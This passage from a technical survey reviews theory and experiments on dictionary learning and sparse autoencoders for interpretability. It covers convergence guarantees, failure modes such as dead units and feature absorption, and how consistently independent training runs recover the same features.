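Ruetz and Schnass extend the theory to MOD and online dictionary learning with thresholding, the methods closest to practice. If the starting dictionary is within a constant over $\log K$ of the true one, each pass removes at least a quarter of the error until the method reaches a target accuracy. Some much worse starts also work if each starting atom overlaps far more with its own true atom than with any other. This is the first such theorem that allows some atoms to be much more common than others. However, if the rarest atom becomes ten times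 rarer, the number of data points in the bound grows a thousandfold, which Ruetz and Schnass consider pessimistic.

### A withdrawn claim about random starts

The corrected version of *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning* (Chatterji and Bartlett, 2017) states that the original NIPS paper's claim of convergence from random initialisation was erroneous. The main theorem now assumes that every entry of the starting dictionary is within $1/(4000M^2m)$ of its true value, where $M$ is the largest amount of any atom in a code. The true entries may be at most twice this bound in size, so the starting dictionary must already reproduce the larger ones fairly well.

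The local result still holds. Their algorithm alternates a noise-tolerant form of $\ell_1$ coding with gradient steps, and the largest error in any entry of the dictionary shrinks by an eighth at each pass, or tenfold in about 17 passes. $m$ can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, without the extra logarithmic factor that Arora and colleagues need, and $K$ can be any fixed power of $d$.

### Complete dictionaries are easier

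A complete dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, and its atoms are linearly independent. If they are also perpendicular, both steps have simple exact solutions. The best code is $D^\top X$ with its small entries set to zero, and the best dictionary is the orthogonal matrix nearest to $XY^\top$. In *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*, Liang, Fattahi and colleagues (2022) prove that the error halves at each pass even if a fixed fraction of the code entries, up to 1 in 144, is non-zero. They extend the method to other complete dictionaries by first transforming the data so that the atoms become nearly perpendicular. Both theorems are local, meaning that the combined starting error of all the atoms must be below a constant divided by $\log d$.

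Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, obtained a global result by changing the problem. When $D$ is invertible, some direction $q$ makes $q^\top X$ equal to a single row of $Y$, which is sparse. They therefore search for the unit vector $q$ that minimises a smooth version of the average of $|q^\top x|$. Suppose the atoms are the two axes of a plane and each point uses one of them, chosen with equal probability and with amounts of similar size. The average is then proportional to $|q_1|+|q_2|$. On the unit circle, this sum is smallest along the axes, where it equals 1, and largest halfway between them, where it is about 1.41.

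Sun and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions, with high probability, every local minimum of their objective corresponds to a row of $Y$. They assume that each code entry is independently non-zero with a fixed probability below one third, and that the non-zero entries are Gaussian. In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) give a method that reaches a minimum from any starting point. The method uses curvature to leave saddle points and doesn't alternate between codes and dictionary.

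This work was partly an attempt to explain an experiment with an alternating method. The researchers ran the method from 100 random starts on small patches of real photographs to find a dictionary of perpendicular atoms. For each image, the final objective values differed by less than 0.1% across starts. This suggests that random starts may be harmless for such dictionaries, although similar values don't prove that the dictionaries were the same.

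### Why random starts fail for overcomplete dictionaries

Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, tested a related method that uses thresholding for the codes on an easy overcomplete problem. The dictionary had 48 atoms in 32 dimensions with a coherence of only 0.18, each data point combined two atoms, and the algorithm received 20,000 new points at every pass. None of ten random starts recovered all 48 atoms; four recovered 46 and six recovered 44.

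The missing atoms always came in pairs. For each pair, the algorithm had found some other atom twice and merged the two missing atoms into one equal mixture. K-means and EM fail in the same way when two centres share one cluster and another centre covers two. If the missing atoms $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the mixture $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ has an overlap of 0.71 with each, far more than any other atom in the dictionary. The algorithm therefore selects the mixture for points that contain either atom, and averaging over both kinds of point gives the same mixture again. Both copies of the duplicated atom keep matching points that contain it, so neither moves away. Schnass sketches a proof that such arrangements are stable even with perfect data, which rules out a general theorem of global convergence for this algorithm.

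A random start almost never gives each true atom its own estimate, just as random starting centres for EM usually miss some cluster. If each of 48 estimates were matched to one of 48 atoms at random, the chance that every atom got one would be about $2\times10^{-20}$. Since Schnass's runs still found more than 90% of the atoms, the basins are evidently much larger than the theorems guarantee, but not large enough for complete recovery.

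Duplicates are easy to detect because their overlap is close to 1. The reconstruction errors also show what is missing, because when the mixture is used in place of $a$, the error lies along $a-b$. Schnass replaces one of each pair of near-duplicates with a candidate built from the errors, and in synthetic tests this always recovered the full dictionary. A version that adds and removes atoms as it runs also recovered dictionaries without $K$ or $m$ as inputs. Experiments support these repairs, but no global guarantee has been proved.

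Some methods of a different design have stronger guarantees. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, September 2026) proves recovery from random starts for an algorithm that looks for one atom at a time. The algorithm starts from a random direction, averages the fraction $1/K$ of the data points that overlap most with it to get a new direction, and repeats. The atom closest to the start appears in more of the selected points than any other atom, and this lead grows until only that atom remains, after three steps with high probability. Finding all the atoms of a 100-atom dictionary with 95% probability takes about 760 independent runs.

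The proof requires perpendicular atoms and a data set that contains every combination of $m$ atoms exactly once, all in equal amounts. Each point with atom 2 but not atom 1 then has a counterpart with atom 1 in place of atom 2, and this symmetry preserves the ranking of the atoms. Correlated features would break this symmetry. For overcomplete dictionaries, *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) gives an efficient method that handles $m$ almost proportional to $d$. According to Christie and colleagues, it estimates the subspaces that the active atoms span and intersects them, much as in the uniqueness argument. They add that the guarantees for standard alternating methods are still only local.

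### How neural activations compare

These theorems assume that a sparse dictionary generated the data. For a language model's activations, nobody knows whether such a dictionary exists or how many atoms it has. A fitted dictionary that is too small can't contain all the true atoms, and Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee weakens with each extra atom.

Features of text are also correlated, whereas the proofs for alternating methods assume that atoms combine almost independently. With 10,000 atoms and 50 active at a time, each atom appears in 0.5% of the data, and under that assumption any given pair appears in about 0.0025%. If one feature accompanies another half the time, the pair appears in 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Ruetz and Schnass allow unequal frequencies but leave the case of atoms that tend to appear together to future work. Recent recovery theorems for SAEs also rest on specific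 assumptions about the data, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026).

Low coherence is doubtful as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers high coherence probably unavoidable in language-model activations. The number of atoms alone sets a limit, since the coherence of $K$ atoms in $d$ dimensions is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-d}{d(K-1)}}.$$

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 80 of them active at a time, on the language model Gemma-2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. Even the best possible dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.014, which guarantees unique codes for at most 36 active atoms. The codes may still be unique with 80, but coherence can't be used to prove it. Nelson and colleagues also point out that because SAE codes can't be negative, SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, and such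 pairs bring the coherence close to 1.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers can make the low-coherence condition hold by fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE and forcing the atoms to be nearly perpendicular. However, the resulting features belong to the altered model and not necessarily to the original.

Most of the alternating proofs assume noiseless data, while Arora and colleagues allow independent Gaussian noise that is weaker than the signal. Dense structure would be more harmful than either. Suppose one direction $d_0$ is active in every data point, in varying amounts. Then for any numbers $c_i$,

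$$y_0d_0+\sum_i y_id_i=\Big(y_0-\sum_i c_iy_i\Big)d_0+\sum_i y_i\,(d_i+c_id_0).$$

Adding any multiple of $d_0$ to an atom therefore need not change the fit or, in general, the number of non-zero entries. A single dense direction creates the problem of inseparable atoms for the whole dictionary. An SAE's constant offset removes only that direction's average contribution.

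## What sparse autoencoder training can get stuck on

A sparse autoencoder can lose accuracy even when its dictionary is right, because it computes each code in a single encoder pass. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, at (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The activation (0.17, 0.3) is 0.4 times the first atom plus 0.2 times the second, and a coding step would find those amounts. An encoder whose weights equal the atoms computes 0.3, 0 and −0.3, keeps only the 0.3, and reconstructs the activation as (0, 0.3).

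Gradient descent updates the encoder and decoder together, so it stalls where the gradient is zero for both. If the loss is smooth and biconvex, these points are exactly the partial minima where an alternating method would stop. The theory of alternating methods therefore still helps explain SAE training.

### When features appear one at a time

Tang and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of unit-length feature directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$ with non-negative amounts, and that each feature is absent with probability at least $S$. If $S$ is close enough to 1, nearly every non-zero activation contains a single feature, and the reconstruction loss is approximately

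$$\tilde L=\sum_{d=1}^{n}M_d\,\big\|w_d-W_D\,\sigma(W_E\,w_d)\big\|^2.$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_D$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and $M_d$ is the probability that feature $d$ appears alone, multiplied by its average squared amount. The formula leaves out offsets and any sparsity penalty.

The approximation error is at most $n^2(1-S)^2C$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any activation. The theorem allows $1-S$ to be as large as $1/n$, but the bound then equals $C$ and gives no information. The bound is useful only when an activation contains far fewer than one feature on average, but SAEs for language models typically have dozens of latents active at once.

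The approximate loss is biconvex as long as each feature keeps activating the same units. The codes then depend linearly on the encoder's weights, so the squared error is convex in each matrix separately. An update that changes which units a feature activates moves training to a different biconvex piece of the loss.

Zero loss requires only that $W_D\,\sigma(W_E w_d)=w_d$ for every feature, and this has many solutions when there are more units than features. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and take three ReLU units whose encoder weights and atoms both point along (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The feature (1, 0) activates the first two units by 0.71 each, and their atoms, scaled by these activations, add up to (1, 0). The feature (0, 1) activates the first and third units, which reconstruct it in the same way. The loss is zero, but every atom is at least 45 degrees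 from both features. A sparsity penalty would disfavor this solution, because the activations for each feature add up to 1.41, whereas a single matching atom would need an activation of 1.

Cui and colleagues study SAEs that use the same weights in the encoder and decoder and have no penalty. They prove that as $S$ approaches 1, the true features are an optimal dictionary, provided that no two of them have a positive overlap. They also state that this optimum is unique if the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features. These conditions are restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and uniqueness fails once an SAE has $2d$ units, since one unit for each axis and one for its negative can rebuild any activation.

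When features are less sparse, they can also cancel each other. In another example from Cui and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions with amounts 1.0 and 0.8. Only 0.2 of the first remains in the activation, so no encoder could recover the original amounts. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the loss to activation coordinates that mix more features.

### One unit for two features

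An example from Tang and colleagues shows how training can get stuck. The features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $M_1=M_2=1$. The SAE has two units and keeps only the larger positive entry of the code. Suppose training has reached

$$W_E=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_D=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each feature activates unit 1 by 1 and unit 2 by 0, so the SAE reconstructs both as (½, ½). The errors are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), each with a squared length of ½, and the loss is 1. Setting both matrices to the identity would reduce the loss to zero.

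All the gradients are nevertheless zero. The gradient for unit 1's atom is −2 times the sum of the two errors, which cancel. The gradient for its encoder weights depends on the overlap of each error with the atom (½, ½), and both overlaps are zero. Unit 2 never activates, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Unit 1 can't improve the fit alone, because multiples of one atom can't rebuild two perpendicular features.

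Tang and colleagues generalise this example to any pattern in which each feature activates exactly one unit and at least one unit responds to several features. They prove that if some encoder can produce such a pattern, there is a partial minimum with that pattern and a positive loss.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. The proof chooses the best decoder for a given encoder, but because of an algebra mistake, it doesn't show that the encoder is the best for that decoder. Suppose $M_1=2$ and $M_2=1$ in the example, and let unit 1 have encoder weights $(a,b)$. The best atom is then proportional to $(2a,b)$, while the best encoder weights for any atom are proportional to the atom itself. The two conditions can't both hold if $a$ and $b$ are positive, so this pattern contains no partial minimum. Each alternating pass doubles the ratio $a/b$, so unit 1 gradually comes to represent feature 1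 alone instead of a merger of both features. Feature 2 then activates nothing, unit 2 is still dead, and the loss is still 1.

### Dead units and restarts

Restarting a dead unit can free training from such a point. In the example with equal weights, suppose unit 2 restarts with encoder weights (1.1, 0) and the atom (0.91, 0). It then responds to feature 1 more strongly than unit 1 does and reconstructs it almost exactly, so the loss falls to 0.5. Only feature 2 still activates unit 1, and gradient descent can turn unit 1's atom towards feature 2 until the loss reaches zero. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead units in a similar way, pointing them towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

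Tang and colleagues tested the idea on a real model by training SAEs with 131,072 units on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for 30,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. Restarting dead units after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This fits their account of how training escapes partial minima, but any method that reactivates dead units would probably lower the loss. The experiment also doesn't show whether the revived units learned real features.

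Many units are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the average activation $\mu$. With offsets at zero, a unit with encoder weights $w$ computes

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

If one coordinate of the activation is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate adds about −10 to a unit's pre-activation on every input, and the unit almost certainly never fires. A weight of +0.01 adds about 10 instead, so the unit fires on every input.

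Let $\gamma$ be the length of $\mu$ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. Simon and colleagues estimate that the share of units that are negative on every one of 100,000 inputs is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001% at $\gamma=1$ and 39% at $\gamma=15$, which is roughly the value of $\gamma$ for the protein model AlphaFold3. TopK SAEs do worse because their units must also compete to be active. With 64 active units out of 8,192, the corresponding formula gives 98% at $\gamma=15$.

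Subtracting the average activation before training prevents most dead units. It cut the share of units dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, another protein model. A popular alternative, the auxiliary loss AuxK, trains dead units to reconstruct what the live ones miss, but it left at least 75% of units dead in the worst cases. The SAE's own offset can learn the average, but this takes far too long when $\gamma$ is large. Language models are less affected, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead units on every language model they tried.

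Other methods prevent units from dying. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead units in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 atoms, and nearly none when training constrains the weights.

Units that fire can still learn features poorly. In synthetic tests in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), some units that counted as dead despite an auxiliary loss did fire occasionally, which the paper interprets as a sign of poor local minima. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a method that left only two units dead but recovered features less accurately than a competing method.

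### Absorption

Suppose an SAE has a broad latent for words that start with S and a narrow one for the word "short". Often only the narrow latent fires on "short", even though the word fits both. In this phenomenon, called feature absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of a broad latent's cases. The broad latent then fails to fire on some inputs that fit its description, and these exceptions are hard to predict from the description.

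Tang and colleagues connect absorption to their patterns of active units. They show that if one unit can respond to every breed of dog, another encoder can give border collies their own unit and leave the first with the remaining breeds. The first unit still responds to several features, so their theorem would imply a partial minimum there. This shows that absorption is possible but doesn't explain why it should be common.

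The sparsity penalty offers a better explanation. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ a perpendicular direction for "short", each with amount 1. Representing "short" with both atoms costs 2. If the narrow latent's atom becomes $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$, it can rebuild the word alone at a cost of 1.41. Partial absorption also helps. If the broad latent keeps an amount $1-\delta$ on this word and the narrow atom covers the rest, the cost is

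$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a family of SAEs like this one, reconstruction stays perfect while the penalty falls.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the problem affects any pair of latents in which one fires only when the other does, whatever the angle between their atoms. A short calculation shows why. Let latent B fire only when latent A does, with an angle $\theta$ between their atoms. Lower A's amount by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of B's amount, and add $\epsilon$ times A's atom to B's atom. The reconstruction doesn't change. B's atom is now longer by a factor of about $1+\epsilon\cos\theta$, so rescaling it to length one raises B's amount by that factor. For each unit of B's amount, the penalty changes by approximately

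$$-\epsilon(1-\cos\theta),$$

which is negative unless the atoms coincide. The argument needs A's amount to be at least $\epsilon$ times B's whenever B fires.

Absorption lowers the training objective, so a better optimiser should produce more of it. Dorrell derives the general condition for ideal dictionary learning, where every code is optimal, but no pair among 3,700 sufficiently active latents of a trained SAE for GPT-2 small violated it on the training data. Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one in a larger dictionary, also removes latents that fire only alongside another.

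### Tests with known features

Tang and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 16,000 units on it. They counted a feature as recovered if the overlap between its direction and some unit's encoder weights exceeded 0.95. They also tested two models related to the SAE: transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which rebuild several layers' activations from one shared code. JumpReLU is an activation function that zeroes every entry below a threshold.

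| Method | Features recovered | With anchoring | Average best overlap, without anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.21 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.98 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.94 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.84 |

The 0% entries mean that no feature's best overlap passed 0.95. A lower threshold wouldn't help the ReLU SAE, because even 16,000 random unit vectors would give an average best overlap of about 0.15. However, the score is computed from encoder weights, and an SAE's atoms can match the features better than its encoder does. The TopK result depends on how many units the SAE keeps active. In separate runs, recovery was 100% with 32 active units, 94% with 64 and 87% with 128.

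These results don't test the theory in the regime where it applies. Each feature is active 1% of the time, so an activation contains ten features on average, and only about one activation in 2,300 contains exactly one feature.

Anchoring adds a penalty that pulls some of the encoder weights and atoms towards directions the researcher already knows. The table covers only the features that were not anchors, and the largest gain for any method was only 4.6 percentage points, for a variant of TopK that sets its limit across a whole batch. An appendix reports a much larger gain for a ReLU SAE, from 0% to 85.5%. But it also gives an average best overlap of only 0.29 for the same run, which is inconsistent with 85.5% at a threshold of 0.95.

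On embeddings from the image model CLIP, 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to about 24%. Here the "true" features were the average embeddings of ImageNet classes. Similar classes have similar averages, so an anchor for one breed of dog may also count as a match for another breed.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a different kind of failure. The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active at a time on average, and in most settings some features appear only alongside a parent feature. For a parent and its child, the ideal objective is lowest when one atom represents the parent and the other represents a mixture of the two. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty and expected them either to recover the features or to learn mixtures of this kind. No run recovered the whole dictionary,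 and no atom met the criterion for a mixture.

Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. The median feature's best overlap with any atom ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, compared with about 0.35 for random atoms, and the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time in the best setting raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs used ordinary small batches, and 2,200 of those runs had enough units to recover everything. These runs also produced no full recovery and no mergers.

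Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is the one-pass encoder, the number of features or the path training takes. The tests used a single random dictionary and no restarts, so other designs may do better. Still, the tests show that a theorem about the best possible dictionary may not describe the one that training finds.

### A training method with a recovery proof

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give what they believe is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers every true feature. Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each unit fires by lowering its bias when it fires more often than a target rate and raising the bias when it almost never fires, which also keeps units from dying.

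The proof covers a simplified version with fixed offsets, shared encoder and decoder weights, and an output so small that the units don't affect one another. At each step, a unit moves towards a weighted average of the activations, with the most weight on those it responds to strongly. This resembles Christie and colleagues' method, which searches for one atom at a time. If there are enough randomly initialized units, each feature has one that starts much closer to it than to any other feature, and that unit becomes almost perfectly aligned with the feature within a fixed number of steps.

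The theorem assumes random Gaussian feature directions, a small fixed limit on the number of features per activation, and features of similar frequency. Features must also rarely appear together. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For 10,000 features, this threshold is 1%. A parent feature appears in 100% of its child's activations, so the theorem excludes the hierarchies that cause absorption. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the share approached $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 6%.

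The number of units the theorem requires is also impractical. With three equally strong features per activation and a firing rate of 1%, it is roughly a million per feature, whereas three or fewer were enough in some of the simulations. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between units, which the proof leaves out. Once one unit has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, so the remaining error no longer pulls other units towards that feature.

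The full method divides units into groups with different target rates, so that some specialise in rare features. The recovery theorem doesn't cover this version, but on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B the method balanced reconstruction against sparsity about as well as TopK. In simulations where half the features were less than a tenth as common as the rest, it found a fair share of the rare ones, while the version with a single target rate missed many more.

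## Whether repeated training runs agree

Real networks come with no list of their features to check an SAE against, so researchers often train a second SAE on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights, and compare the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting both the reconstruction loss and how well such runs agree.

### Matching two dictionaries

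The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 3,012 in the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs each atom with exactly one atom of the other dictionary so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For atoms of length one, similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and the average under the best pairing $\pi$ is

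$$\frac1K\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{K}d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Some researchers instead report the share of pairs with a cosine above a threshold, often 0.7. This is fairly loose, because atoms with that cosine are 46 degrees apart, but it is still far above the 0.15 or so that a large random dictionary would give in 768 dimensions.

Codes need their own measure. After matching the atoms, let $S$ and $S'$ be the sets of atoms that the two SAEs activate on the same input. Their overlap is

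$$\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}.$$

If two runs each activate 40 atoms and 20 of them match, the overlap is 20 out of 60 distinct atoms, or 0.33. Two random sets of 40 atoms from 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The best available partner may still be a poor match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2 2B, the smallest run reconstructed activations nearly as well as the largest. Matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms gave the same partner for 67% of the smallest run's latents, but only 2% also had cosines above 0.7 for both weights and atoms. With 50 million activations, these figures rose to 83% and 29%. In another SAE, one pair with middling similarity matched a latent for medical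 topics with one for mathematical notation and code.

If an SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features, two runs can both recover the true dictionary only if they agree. If both runs find every true atom to within an angle $\alpha$, matched atoms are at most $2\alpha$ apart, so in a pair 46 degrees apart, at least one atom misses the true direction by 23 degrees or more. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The 80 best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the full dictionaries of two runs agreed only to 0.77. Spare atoms can differ between runs that have both found every true feature, so a low average doesn't mean that every atom is wrong.

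Agreement between runs is not enough to show that they found the true features, because two runs can share their errors. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, standard SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true dictionary. When the training objective favours mixtures of features over the individual features, better training would make the runs agree on the mixtures.

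### How much trained SAEs agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its atom both matched the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

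Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was about 0.10. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to know about.

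Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms, and 0.79 on Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since an average over atoms is more lenient than a threshold that the encoder weights must also pass. But average alignment was also lower in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia pair, at 0.72 for latents whose two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest.

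The settings also differed. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels and reported the most consistent one, which on Pythia was 20 active latents, the fewest they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of active latents or the size of the dictionary grows. The two teams used different parts of the network. Training length can't explain the gap, because longer training increases agreement and Paulo and Belrose trained for 16 times as many tokens. Dictionary size alone can't explain it either, given the result on Gemma. Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on details of the training recipe, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

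Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between runs with ReLU SAEs than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the opposite, measuring 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia and 0.82 for TopK. Dead units probably explain much of this difference. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many of them, and there is no reason for a unit that never fires to point in the same direction in two runs. More generally, their rarest latents agreed least. For TopK, the average cosine was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent group.

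Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, included a loss that revives dead latents and again found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. They called an atom stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. On GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents had 81% stable atoms and 0.3% unstable ones, while a TopK SAE with 64 active latents had 52% and 10%. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). Allowing more active latents in TopK SAEs likewise improved the fit but reduced stability.

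The main experiment used 96 TopK runs, enough to estimate how reliably each latent reappears. Most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing randomly chosen stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents were still unstable.

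The unstable atoms have some structure, since they occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace that contains them in one run also fits the unstable atoms from other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorems for dictionaries don't apply to such a group. Different runs recover the same plane but different directions within it. This mechanism can produce the instability seen in GPT-2, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it accounts for every unstable atom.

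They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable atoms collapsed, but automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well. In this control, comparing runs revealed a problem that someone reading only the descriptions could have missed.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

Two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still encode the same activation differently. In the earlier example of atoms that always appear together, the mixtures $e_1$ and $e_2$ could reconstruct $3d_1+3d_2$ as well as $d_1$ and $d_2$. If a dictionary contains all four atoms, one encoder can use $d_1$ and $d_2$ and another $e_1$ and $e_2$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active atoms, but their codes share no atoms.

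Nelson and colleagues turn this example into an impossibility theorem. For some dictionaries, whenever a continuous encoder with at most $k$ active atoms achieves a given reconstruction error, another such encoder achieves the same error but activates different atoms on some inputs. Their proof uses a dictionary that lies entirely in a $k$-dimensional subspace, which no useful SAE would have. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how often the codes of real SAEs are undetermined.

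A second theorem gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes, apart from order and sign:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with error at most $\epsilon$.
- Both dictionaries satisfy a restricted isometry condition on the union of the active sets of any two observed codes.
- The combinations are rich enough. For every atom, two codes must sometimes have that atom and no other in common, and any two atoms must sometimes appear in codes with nothing in common.
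- Within each combination, the amounts vary independently enough to fill a region of positive volume.

As $\epsilon$ goes to zero with everything else fixed, the differences between the runs also go to zero. The proof extends the intersection argument for classical dictionaries. Two accurate SAEs must cover nearly the same flat patches of activation space, so intersecting the patches gives nearly the same atoms. The richness condition excludes a latent that fires only alongside another, because any two codes that contain the dependent latent also contain its companion.

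Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the original proof when they formalised it in Lean with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The proof assumed that the amounts were diverse among all activations with a given combination in one SAE, but it needed them to be diverse among the activations that also shared a combination in the other SAE. The theorem holds with the corrected condition, which is the last one in the list. The Lean proof covers a version of the statement without probabilities.

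### Better encoders

Nelson and colleagues then changed a standard TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative amounts, so that one atom can represent a direction and its opposite. Next, they added a penalty on overlaps between atoms that are likely to be active together, to bring the dictionary closer to the isometry condition. Finally, they replaced the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code over five steps:

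$$z^{\text{new}}=\text{top}_k\big(Mz+W(x-b)\big).$$

Here $\text{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ entries of largest size, and training chooses the matrices $M$ and $W$. To see why repetition helps, ignore the offset $b$ and set $W=D^\top$ and $M=I-D^\top D$. The expression in brackets is then

$$z+D^\top(x-Dz),$$

so each step corrects the code using the part of the activation that it doesn't yet explain. Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.5 and the true amounts are 1 and 1. A single pass returns 1.5 for each, because each atom also picks up half of the other's contribution. The following steps return 0.75, 1.13, 0.94 and 1.03. A one-pass encoder could learn weights that correct this particular pair, but it can't do so for every combination in a large overcomplete dictionary.

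The table gives the overlap between the active atoms of two runs, each with 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time. The synthetic data come from a random dictionary of the same size, and DINOv2 is an image model. The last column is the average squared error on Pythia activations scaled to length one.

| SAE | Synthetic | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 | Error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
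| Signed codes | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the three changes together nearly solve the problem. The starting point of 0.11 exaggerates the gain, though, because the true amounts in these data are often negative, and a TopK SAE with non-negative codes would need two atoms for each feature. The step from 0.49 to 0.997 is more informative. The main obstacle was the one-pass encoder: with signed codes, the dictionaries already had an average matched cosine of 0.94, and the same dictionaries gave an overlap of 0.91 when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit.

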